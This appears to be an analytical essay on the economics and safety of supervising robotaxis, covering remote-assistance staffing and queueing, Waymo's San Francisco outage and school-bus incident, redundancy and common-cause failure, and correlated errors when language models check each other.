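| One remote watcher for ten cars | The person, if looking at the right screen | Depends on what else needs attention | $0.20 |
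| Remote help on request | The car's software | Seconds or longer after the car sends a request | About $0.09 at Waymo |

### Watching every mile

A person in the car can catch failures that the software does not detect. A monitor who sees cones across the lane can brake even if the car has not recognised the closure. Tesla put employees in its Austin robotaxis for this purpose. It pays them a full wage for every hour the car is on the road, so the labour cost is about the same as a taxi's.

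Moving that person to a remote desk saves little if each remote watcher still monitors only one car. The company gains some flexibility because a watcher can switch to another car as soon as the first one parks. But the watcher now sees the road through cameras, over a wireless link that adds a delay. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 65 mph travels 29 feet in that time, before the watcher has begun to react. Baidu nevertheless uses remote driving when needed on Chinese freeways, according to Walker Smith and Wansley.

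Savings begin when one person supervises several cars, but then more than one car may need the supervisor at the same time. If each of ten cars needs the supervisor 1% of the time, two or more will need help at once for about 15 seconds in every hour. If each needs the supervisor 5% of the time, the overlap grows to about five minutes an hour, during which at least one car has nobody to help it. Public figures on how many cars each person supervises are poor. A reader's comment under a 2025 article by Koopman relays a webinar attendee's claim that Chinese robotaxi companies have passed ten cars per remote supervisor, which is third-hand evidence at best.

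All three arrangements depend on a person staying alert while almost nothing happens. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when little happens. She also argued that people lose skills they seldom use, and that they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is at its hardest. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

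Monitors quickly lose practice at stepping in as cars improve. If a car needs a correction every 100 miles, a monitor travelling at 15 mph steps in about once a shift. If it needs one every 10,000 miles, the monitor waits about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. People who check the work of software agents also get less practice as the agents improve.

Better software can make a supervised car more dangerous if the person monitoring it becomes less attentive. Suppose a car fails once every 1,000 miles and the monitor catches 99% of the failures, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. Engineers then cut the failure rate to one every 10,000 miles, but the monitor grows bored and catches only half. Now one failure gets through every 20,000 miles, five times as many as before. A company therefore cannot judge a supervised car's safety by the software's failure rate alone. The catch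 rates in this example are invented, and real ones would have to come from the companies that employ monitors.

Inattention also raises the failure rate below which a watcher is no longer worth his wage. The earlier threshold of one failure in 2,000 trips applies to a watcher who catches every failure. If he catches only a share q of them, the threshold becomes w/(q × c), where w is the watcher's cost per trip and c is the cost of an uncaught failure. A watcher who catches half the failures is worth paying only if at least one trip in 1,000 fails.

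### Help on request

Waymo, Aurora and most of their rivals now use remote staff who wait for requests from the cars. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, a trained agent reviews the scene, answers, and returns to a pool to take the next request from any car. Answers arrive on average within "a matter of seconds", and most exchanges last only seconds. The questions range from whether a passenger has left the car dirty to which path to take around an obstacle.

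Agents in such a pool avoid Bainbridge's half-hour limit because each request gives them something to do, but they arrive with no knowledge of the scene. Koopman (2025) argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that the often-quoted ten-second takeover time is realistic only when the person is mentally ready and nothing unusual is happening. If the car asks for help because the scene has turned chaotic, he would allow 45 seconds or a minute. A car cannot wait that long to avoid a collision, so its software must bring it to a stable state before the person can help.

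According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but hit a schoolchild, who reported minor injuries. The software alone handled the braking, as Waymo intends. After the crash, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

This arrangement is cheap because it has no human check, which might have caught the closed-lane entries. Koopman thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it should request help. One of his examples is Cruise's October 2023 crash, in which the car moved off without waiting for an agent.

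### How many agents a fleet needs

The number of agents a fleet needs depends on the number of cars on the road (V), the requests each car sends per hour (r) and the minutes each request takes (m). On average, V × r × m/60 agents are busy. If 1,000 cars each send two requests an hour and each request takes 90 seconds, an average of 50 agents are busy.

A company that averages 50 requests in progress and has exactly 50 agents would soon have a long queue, because requests arrive unevenly and agents cannot use idle time to answer later ones. If requests arrive independently of one another, the number in progress typically varies by about the square root of its average. A common rule is therefore to add twice that square root in spare agents. Here that means about 64 agents in total, and roughly 4% of requests would have to wait.

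Slack grows with the square root of the load, so a large pool needs proportionally less of it. The table shows how many agents are needed for fewer than 5% of requests to wait when the total load is enough to keep 100 agents busy. It uses the standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length.

| How the company organises its agents | Agents needed in total | Share of time each agent is busy |
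|---|---|---|
| One pool | 119 | 84% |
| Ten separate pools | 170 | 59% |
| A hundred separate pools | 400 | 25% |

When all cities share one pool of agents, a free agent can take the next request from any city, so agents who would otherwise sit idle during a lull in Miami can help cars waiting in Phoenix. Sharing agents this way favours companies with large fleets, while the first few cars in a new business are expensive to supervise.

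The advantage shrinks as the pool grows. Slack adds about 27% to a load of 55 and 10% to a load of 400. A company of Waymo's size already has most of the saving, so further cuts in cost per mile have to come mainly from fewer or shorter requests. For example, Motional, a robotaxi developer, told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share fell to about 6% after it improved its software's lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres. The company didn't give the total number of interactions, so the figures show a change in what cars needed help with but only suggest that they needed help less often.

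Companies also cannot pool all their support staff. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request and reserves collisions, police contact and towing for a senior team based in the United States. Because that team is smaller, it needs proportionally more spare staff. Crews who retrieve stranded cars have to be in the same city as the cars, so a company needs separate crews in every market.

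A company also needs to employ far more agents than it has on duty at once. May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, so a shift of seven and three-quarter hours includes just under seven hours of active work. Filling one post around the clock takes nearly five employees, each working five such shifts a week. Aurora covers the day with 12-hour shifts, which need fewer handovers but keep each person on duty longer.

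### Waymo's 70 agents and Cruise's 1.5 workers

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet that drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. That is about 340 miles per agent-hour and less than two minutes of agent time per ride.

At the assumed $30 an hour, remote assistance cost Waymo about 9 cents a mile, or 88 cents a ride. A watcher in every car would have cost $2 a mile, or about $20 a ride including empty miles between passengers. The actual wage bill for remote assistance is probably lower, because about half of the agents work in the Philippines. But the estimate covers only these agents, who Waymo told Markey are a small part of the staff supporting the fleet, alongside mechanics, cleaners, charging staff and managers.

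A fleet that drives four million miles a week at 15 mph has about 1,600 cars driving at a time on average, or 23 for each of the 70 agents. This ratio is a better guide to how busy the agents are than the 43 cars per agent in the full fleet of 3,000, because many of those cars are charging, parked or under repair at any given moment.

Waymo's low staffing shows that requests for help use little labour, which is what matters for cost, but the requests could be either rare or short. Seventy agents supply 4,200 minutes of work an hour, while the fleet drives about 23,800 miles. If a request takes 30 seconds, the agents could in principle handle one every 2.8 miles. If it takes five minutes, they could handle at most one every 28 miles. Waymo also says that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, so the cars could send more requests than the agents could handle.

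Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, and its cars requested help every four to five miles. A car at 15 mph that needs help every 4.5 miles makes 3.3 requests an hour. If each request takes a minute, a fleet of 300 such cars would keep about 17 agents busy and need about 25 on duty, or one for every 12 cars. That is far fewer than 1.5 workers per car, so either Cruise's requests took far longer than a minute or most of those workers did other jobs, such as retrieving, charging and cleaning cars.

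The cost depends on whether the number refers to workers on shift or employees on the payroll. If it means workers on shift, Cruise was paying $45 per vehicle-hour at the assumed wage, or $3 a mile, which is more than a driver would cost. If it means employees, each working 40 hours a week, the cost was $1,800 per vehicle per week, or about $1.35 a mile at the 1,300 miles a week that a Waymo car averaged in 2026. Cruise's cars may well have driven less, which would raise the cost per mile. On either reading, Cruise would still have had to pay most of its operations staff even if it had eliminated requests entirely.

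### When many cars need help at once

The staffing formula assumes that cars send requests independently, but some events affect hundreds of cars at once. If 10% of a 3,000-car fleet sends a request at the same moment, 70 agents have 300 requests to handle. If each request takes one minute, the last cars wait about four minutes for an agent. If each takes five minutes, they wait about 20, and longer if new requests keep arriving.

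On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic signals dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases it also sent a request for an agent to confirm that the car could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this precaution in its early deployment and had found it effective in smaller outages.

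The cars kept operating well for the first hours of the outage. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for human help rose well above normal, responses slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer during the outage, and more than 96% of those ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary congestion or other drivers. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

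Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, the total would have been about 117 agent-hours, less than two hours' work for a pool of 70. The requests overwhelmed the agents because so many came in a short period, on top of the usual work from other cities. Gridlock probably also made each request slower to resolve. Bryant Walker Smith noticed, in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who treats each car separately may tell one to move when another is in its way.

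The city bore much of the burden. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totalling more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire, and a city transit vehicle was delayed for 41 minutes. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA cautions that its records do not separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage, and that busy staff reported fewer incidents than took place.

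Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems right, although the two are hard to separate here because a software rule generated the requests. A more cautious rule generates more requests in a crisis, so, as Koopman observes, a company that uses one needs more staff in reserve. The precaution cost little when a few signals failed, but in a citywide outage it put hundreds of cars in the same queue.

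Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and its staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Neither change helps if cars cannot reach an agent. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

A company could instead hire enough agents for the surge. Keeping 300 agents on duty rather than 70 would raise the cost from 9 cents a mile to about 38 cents, adding roughly $60 million a year at the assumed wage. This is still far below the cost of a driver in every car, but on most days 230 of the agents would have almost nothing to do. On-call staff would cost less but would take time to arrive. At a hearing in March 2026, a San Francisco supervisor asked Waymo for a workforce that could expand in emergencies, The Voice of San Francisco reported.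 Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity.

The cheaper method is to take cars off the road. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they are overloaded. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, Waymo cut its fleet before a storm in November 2026 and paused service at about 11 am, but two of its cars still got stuck, one of them blocking a flooded junction. A company can do this before a storm it has tracked, but an earthquake would come without warning, when the cars were already on the streets that ambulances need.

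### Wrong answers

A request for remote help can fail even when an agent responds at once. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. The investigation is still open, and the NTSB is looking into another passing on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

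Koopman describes a similar error in San Francisco. A remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction and was involved in a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way. No one was seriously injured.

Human error therefore limits how reliable the whole system can be. Suppose agents answer one request for every ten miles driven and get 99.9% of them right. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would receive 400 wrong answers a week. Most would be harmless, such as a mistake about a dirty seat, but a few would concern school buses and red lights. The company can reduce these errors by training agents better or by sending fewer requests. It should also treat errors differently according to their consequences, since the wrong "no" about the school bus put children at risk, while a wrong "yes" would have made the car wait briefly.

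Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and immediately suspends an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained. Measuring handling time is reasonable for a company that wants short queues, but each second saved per request leaves the agent less time to look at the scene.

### Is the car in charge?

Six of the seven companies that answered Markey say that the driving software stays in control throughout and the remote person only advises. Waymo's software can reject a suggested path, for example if a cyclist is about to enter it. Zoox says that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is on the road, even if the agent was looking at an old image. If the link fails, the cars are designed to stop safely or pull over. In 2025, Waymo also commissioned an audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, which confirmed that Waymo's practices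 follow the industry's guidance on remote assistance.

Tesla is the exception in allowing staff to drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training.

The school-bus case exposes a gap in this defence. The software is good at rejecting a suggested path that leads into something its sensors can see, but bad at checking a fact it requested because it could not establish that fact itself. The car in Austin had no evidence against the agent's "No", so it had no reason to reject it. Senator Markey's office persuasively cites the case as grounds for doubting the companies' assurance. Its suggestions that the agent may have lacked an American driving licence or received a delayed picture are weaker, because the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's connection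 is faster than from abroad, and a bus that is loading children looks much the same a quarter of a second later.

Koopman goes further and says that companies should call any remote work that affects a car's motion "driving". Whoever decides to enter a junction on red is normally the driver and takes the blame. However, he doesn't want companies to pass the blame for every crash on to low-paid remote staff, and thinks the law needs to divide responsibility more carefully. The companies' best answer is that their agents, unlike ordinary drivers, never have to react in time to prevent a collision. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the agent doesn't steer or brake but can still cause the car to do something illegal.

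Latency, the delay on the link between car and agent, has received more attention than it probably deserves. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. May Mobility averages 100 to 140 but gave Markey's office a worst case of 500. Zoox's worst case is 333, and Nuro, another developer, reports 200. At Motional, data take 300 milliseconds to reach the agent and 80 to return. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office objects that each company is setting its own safety limit, since no federal standard exists. That criticism is fair for remote driving, but an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a stopped car waiting several seconds for advice. The length of the queue and the time a person takes to understand the scene matter much more.

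Markey's stronger complaint is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo called the frequency a trade secret that would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress. In the same letter, it argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its system performs. Both claims can be true only if the number is informative to engineers but misleading to everyone else. Waymo could address the second claim by counting only the requests that an agent answered, or only those that changed what the car did. Markey had also asked for the latter figure.

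Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen materially over time. That could be real progress, but a company can also cut requests by letting its software proceed when it is less certain, which saves the same labour. Koopman warns that pressure to minimise requests works against safety for this reason. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need both the request rate and the rate of errors that no agent saw, such as the closed-lane entries. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance and is drafting legislation to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

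## Redundancy and why a second safeguard buys less than it seems

When a computer or a brake fails at speed, the car needs a response sooner than a remote agent can give one, so it has to carry its own backup. Duplicating a part usually adds far fewer nines of reliability than it would if the two parts failed independently, because a single cause can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

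### What a driverless car carries twice

Waymo (2020) listed the backups in its cars. Two independent sources power the critical driving systems. The steering has two sets of motors and controllers, either of which can steer the car, and a full second braking system can stop it if the main one fails. Two inertial units, which track the car's motion, check each other, and duplicate wiring carries commands to the controls. Separate collision-avoidance systems scan the road and slow or stop the car if the main software misses an obstacle. All the backups except these collision-avoidance systems cover broken parts and don't guard against errors of perception.

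In 2020, Waymo's cars ran a secondary computer in the background that would bring the car to a stop if the main one failed. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) instead describes two computers that normally work as one unit, either of which can take over the driving if the other develops a fault.

### Stopping safely or driving on

A fail-safe system stops in a safe state after a fault, while a fail-operational system keeps working. Waymo's 2020 backup computer was fail-safe. Its 2026 design is fail-operational for a single fault, although Fox News notes that after a serious failure the car may still stop rather than finish the trip.

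A safe stop on a side street costs little. The car pulls up at the kerb, the passenger waits for another and the company sends a crew. On a freeway, a car in a middle lane has to cross other lanes to reach the shoulder, while traffic behind it travels 95 feet per second at 65 mph. If the backup can only brake, the car stops in fast traffic, so a useful freeway backup must also detect its surroundings and steer. Waymo varies the response with the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the fault.

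A backup that can keep driving also saves money. Suppose a computer fails once in 10,000 hours of driving. At an average of 15 mph, Waymo's fleet drove about 267,000 hours a week in early 2026. If the backup could only stop the car, about 27 cars a week would stop on the road and need help. If both computers can drive, there are about 53 faults a week because twice as many computers can break, but most of those cars can drive themselves to a depot.

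### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose two computers each have probability p of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, both computers fail in the same hour with probability p². If a share β of each computer's failures has a cause that disables both, that probability becomes roughly βp + (1 − β)²p². The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

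If p is 1 in 10,000 and β is 5%, the chance of a shared failure, βp, is 1 in 200,000, while the chance that both computers fail by coincidence is only about 1 in 110 million. The second computer therefore cuts complete failures 20-fold, or 1.3 nines. If failures were independent, it would cut them 10,000-fold, or four nines. At these invented rates, a fleet of Waymo's size would lose both computers in a car more than once a week, compared with once in seven years with independent failures.

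| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both fail in a given hour | Reduction from adding the second computer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 million | 10,000-fold |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million | 900-fold |
| 1% | 1 in 990,000 | 99-fold |
| 5% | 1 in 200,000 | 20-fold |
| 20% | 1 in 50,000 | 5-fold |

A second computer can cut the failure rate by a factor of at most 1/β, where β is the share of a computer's failures that come from causes that also disable the other. This limit holds however good the computers are. A third computer adds almost nothing if the shared causes disable all three. Cutting β from 5% to 1% makes the pair five times safer, so engineers can gain more by separating the two copies than by adding another.

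β depends on what the two computers have in common. Waymo connects its computers to the vehicle's liquid cooling system, so a leak could overheat both if they share a loop. Shared software is a bigger worry, because two computers running the same program will misread the same cones. According to Fox News, none of the cars that entered closed freeway lanes in the spring had a failed computer. For failures of that kind, β is close to 100%, and a second computer running the same software adds almost no protection.

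### Separately written programs share mistakes

One remedy is to run different software on each computer. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write N programs from one specification. The programs run in parallel, and a voter compares their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early uses, in the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signals. Each used two programs. Comparing two programs can show that they disagree but not which is right, so when they do, the Airbus system disconnects and the railway signals turn red. With three programs, the majority can outvote one that errs, and the system can keep running.

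Voting delivers its full benefit only if separately written programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson tested whether they do. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

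Twenty-three of the programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

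The shared faults came from difficult geometry. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggested that testing catches random slips more easily than common misconceptions, which would leave the shared faults behind.

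The experiment was limited to short programs, of no more than about 1,000 lines, nearly all written by students with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper claimed only that the method's reliability might be lower than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that the method was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability levels life-critical systems need. Testing whether two highly reliable programs ever fail together takes as long as testing whether an equally reliable single program ever fails.

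*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of its 69 attempts, which used different combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests. Across a million cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

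Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million cases for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three. But about 68% of the trios never failed, and the rest averaged roughly 416 failures each, so voting either eliminated failures or left them about as frequent as in a single program. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average was about 173.

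In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Walker Smith and Wansley hope that competition between robotaxi companies will leave several independently developed driving systems, which a future car could combine for greater safety. The two experiments suggest that such a car would be safer, but by much less than the systems' separate failure rates imply.

### When AI models check each other

Writing N programs used to cost about N times as much as writing one, so only a few critical systems used the method. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap. They have also made it cheap to add checks, such as asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, taking the majority answer from several models, or having one model check another's work. Asking the same model again removes random errors but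 not consistent ones, which will reappear in most of the answers.

Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, today's best models may be worse checks on each other than weaker ones were.

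*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied two models judging the same claims. Both accepted the same false claim about 13% of the time. If each model accepts a share p of false claims and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both accept a share p² + ρp(1 − p). This is nearly the common-cause formula, with ρ in place of β. The correlation in these tests was 0.25, so a second model could cut undetected errors by at most a factor of four.

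Choosing the second model from a different family (Llama and Qwen, for example, are separate families) helped only a little. In tests that read each model's judgement from its internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing families reduced the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because they depend as much on how often each model errs as on how similar the errors are.

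Correlation can be much higher on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those correlations are based on the size of errors, not on whether answers were right or wrong, so they do not translate directly into a β.

### What another pass buys

Each extra check costs about as much as the one before and adds less. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, k judges are worth k/(1 + 0.39(k − 1)) independent votes.

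| Number of judges, and cost relative to one | Equivalent independent votes | Gain from each added judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | n/a |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 0.06 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 0 |

The panel of nine judges scored 72.0% on the main set of questions, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. People also disagree on some of these questions, so an answer isn't always simply right or wrong, but Kohli found that question difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main set.

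Voting among models does not reliably beat the best single model on questions with firm answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote did not always select it because the models that erred usually chose the same wrong option.

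If every model gets a question wrong, no method that picks among their answers can get it right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models it tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models implied only about 2.3%, so pairwise correlations understate how often all the models fail together. The estimate rests on few failures, and newer models would probably miss fewer of these problems.

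Redundancy gives better results when it is compared with an average program rather than the best one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, removing a quarter of the failures at five times the generation cost. The gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

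A second check can still be worth its price. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, each undetected error costs $20, and a check by a similar model costs 10 cents. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the check cuts undetected errors from 10% to about 3.3% of false claims and the expected loss per false claim from $2.00 to $0.65. Further checks can save at most the remaining 65 cents. This estimate excludes the cost of reviewing true claims that the second model rejects.

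A different kind of check may help more than another model's opinion. The result of running a program's tests, for example, does not depend on a model's judgment of what the code does. Gorbett and colleagues also describe an inexpensive check that needs no answer key, which is to ask each model about a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that it is smaller, both have made a mistake. The check exposed 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, but it cannot detect a shared error when each model's two answers are consistent with each other.

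### Cameras, lidar, radar and the price of a car

Sensors that work in different ways share fewer causes of failure than copies of the same sensor. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars in its sixth-generation equipment, with overlapping views. Cameras read colours and signs but need an outside source of light. Lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses, so it works in the dark. Radar, which uses radio waves, works in severe weather. Waymo (2026) argues that lidar and radar are needed to compensate when a camera's view is limited.

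Extra sensors help when one is blinded, but the software can misinterpret a scene even when every sensor works. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* reports that Waymo paused service in five cities after a software patch failed to stop its cars driving into standing water. Better sensors may help the software recognise water, but they all feed the same software.

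Tesla relies on cameras alone. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argues that people drive by sight, and that when lidar or radar contradicts the cameras, the software has to guess which is right. The A310's two channels pose the same problem when they disagree. Engineers can make the car brake if any sensor reports an obstacle, which makes missed obstacles rarer but false alarms more common, and needless braking can cause rear-end collisions. Musk is right that extra sensors have a drawback, but that does not show that cameras would do better alone. Neither company seems to have published failure rates for the same software with and without the extra sensors.

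Price has been Tesla's stronger argument, because the cars it sells already have cameras. An older University of San Francisco estimate, cited in Steel for Fuel's *Autonomy is real now*, put Waymo's equipment at $167,160 per car, well above the co-chief executive's upper figure of $100,000. Electrek reports a target of under $20,000 for the sixth generation, with 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five. Waymo attributes the savings to sharper cameras, its own chips and falling lidar and radar prices. It removed more than half of its cameras but kept all three kinds of sensor, which is consistent with an extra copy of a sensor adding less reliability than a different kind.

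Morgan Stanley estimates that Waymo's new Ojai costs about $125,000 and its older Jaguar about $200,000, according to The Next Web. The Ojai's base vehicle reportedly costs about $38,000, so if Waymo met its $20,000 equipment target, the total should be about $58,000. Installation and other costs may explain the other $67,000, or Waymo may still be far from its target. Waymo had only about 300 Ojais in commercial service when it opened them to all riders in three markets, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026).

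The table spreads each price over five years at 1,300 miles a week, or 338,000 miles. It leaves out financing, repairs and resale value.

| Vehicle or equipment | Reported cost | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar, complete | About $200,000 | 59 cents |
| Waymo's Ojai, complete | About $125,000 | 37 cents |
| Waymo's equipment, its co-chief executive's upper figure | $100,000 | 30 cents |
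| Waymo's sixth-generation equipment, target | Under $20,000 | Under 6 cents |
| Baidu's robotaxi, complete | Under $30,000 | Under 9 cents |

Baidu's robotaxi also carries lidar, so lidar cannot explain most of the difference between its price and Waymo's. Musk said in 2024 that Tesla's two-seat Cybercab would cost less than $30,000, about the same as Baidu's vehicle.

Sensors look cheap compared with supervision. At the $2 a mile assumed earlier, a monitor in a car that drives 1,300 miles a week costs $2,600 a week. Even if a camera-only design saved the whole $20,000, the saving would disappear if weaker sensing kept the monitor in the car for eight more weeks.

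## What it costs to enter new territory

A company pays about the same for monitors' wages and car sensors wherever its cars drive. Opening in a new city adds an entry cost, which the company pays before it collects its first fare there and recovers only if enough cars drive in that city for long enough. Entry can also raise the failure rate, because new streets contain situations that never came up on the old ones.

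### From mapping to an open service

Waymo's recent openings follow a fairly fixed order, starting with human drivers. Technical.ly reported that Waymo planned to have people drive its cars to map Pittsburgh and Baltimore before letting the cars drive themselves. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes a similar start in Germany, with street mapping and tests by specialist drivers.

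During the tests, engineers compare the software's driving with a proven baseline, identify what is unusual about the city and refine the software where necessary, according to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). The company may also need permits. Waymo received its final approval in San Diego in August 2026, according to Aere's *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch in San Diego* (2026).

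After Waymo removes the safety drivers in a new city, its employees ride first, as The Robot Report described for Miami and four other cities in late 2025. People on a waiting list ride next, followed by the general public. Waymo carried its first public riders in Dallas in February 2026. By the time it opened the service to everyone on 4 August, nearly 150,000 people from the list had ridden, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo adds airports and freeways last. That August, it was still testing at a Dallas airport and had yet to begin driverless tests on the city's freeways.

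Waymo now enters cities much faster than it used to. It took years to expand from Chandler, a suburb, to the whole Phoenix area, according to Electrek, but in November 2025 it announced five new cities at once. *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Waymo would remove its supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. By mid-October, anyone in San Diego or Tampa could hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

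The last stage, from the first public riders to opening to everyone, shows no such trend. Orlando, Dallas and San Antonio all took their first public riders in February 2026, according to Waymo's list of announcements, but Orlando opened to everyone after about seven weeks, Dallas after more than five months and San Antonio after nearly eight. San Diego and Tampa took six weeks. The number of cars available and the length of the waiting list probably matter as much here as the software.

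| Step | Does the company repeat it in each city? | Effect of experience on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Yes, for every street in the service area | Falls as software does more of the labelling |
| Supervised driving and local repairs | Yes | Falls if the city resembles earlier ones |
| Permits | Usually | Falls where one regulator handles several cities |
| Depots, chargers and local crews | Yes | Falls little, because land and labour have local prices |
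| Remote assistance | Partly, since one centre can serve several cities | Falls as the shared pool grows |
| Small driverless service | Yes | Falls if the company can shorten the trial |
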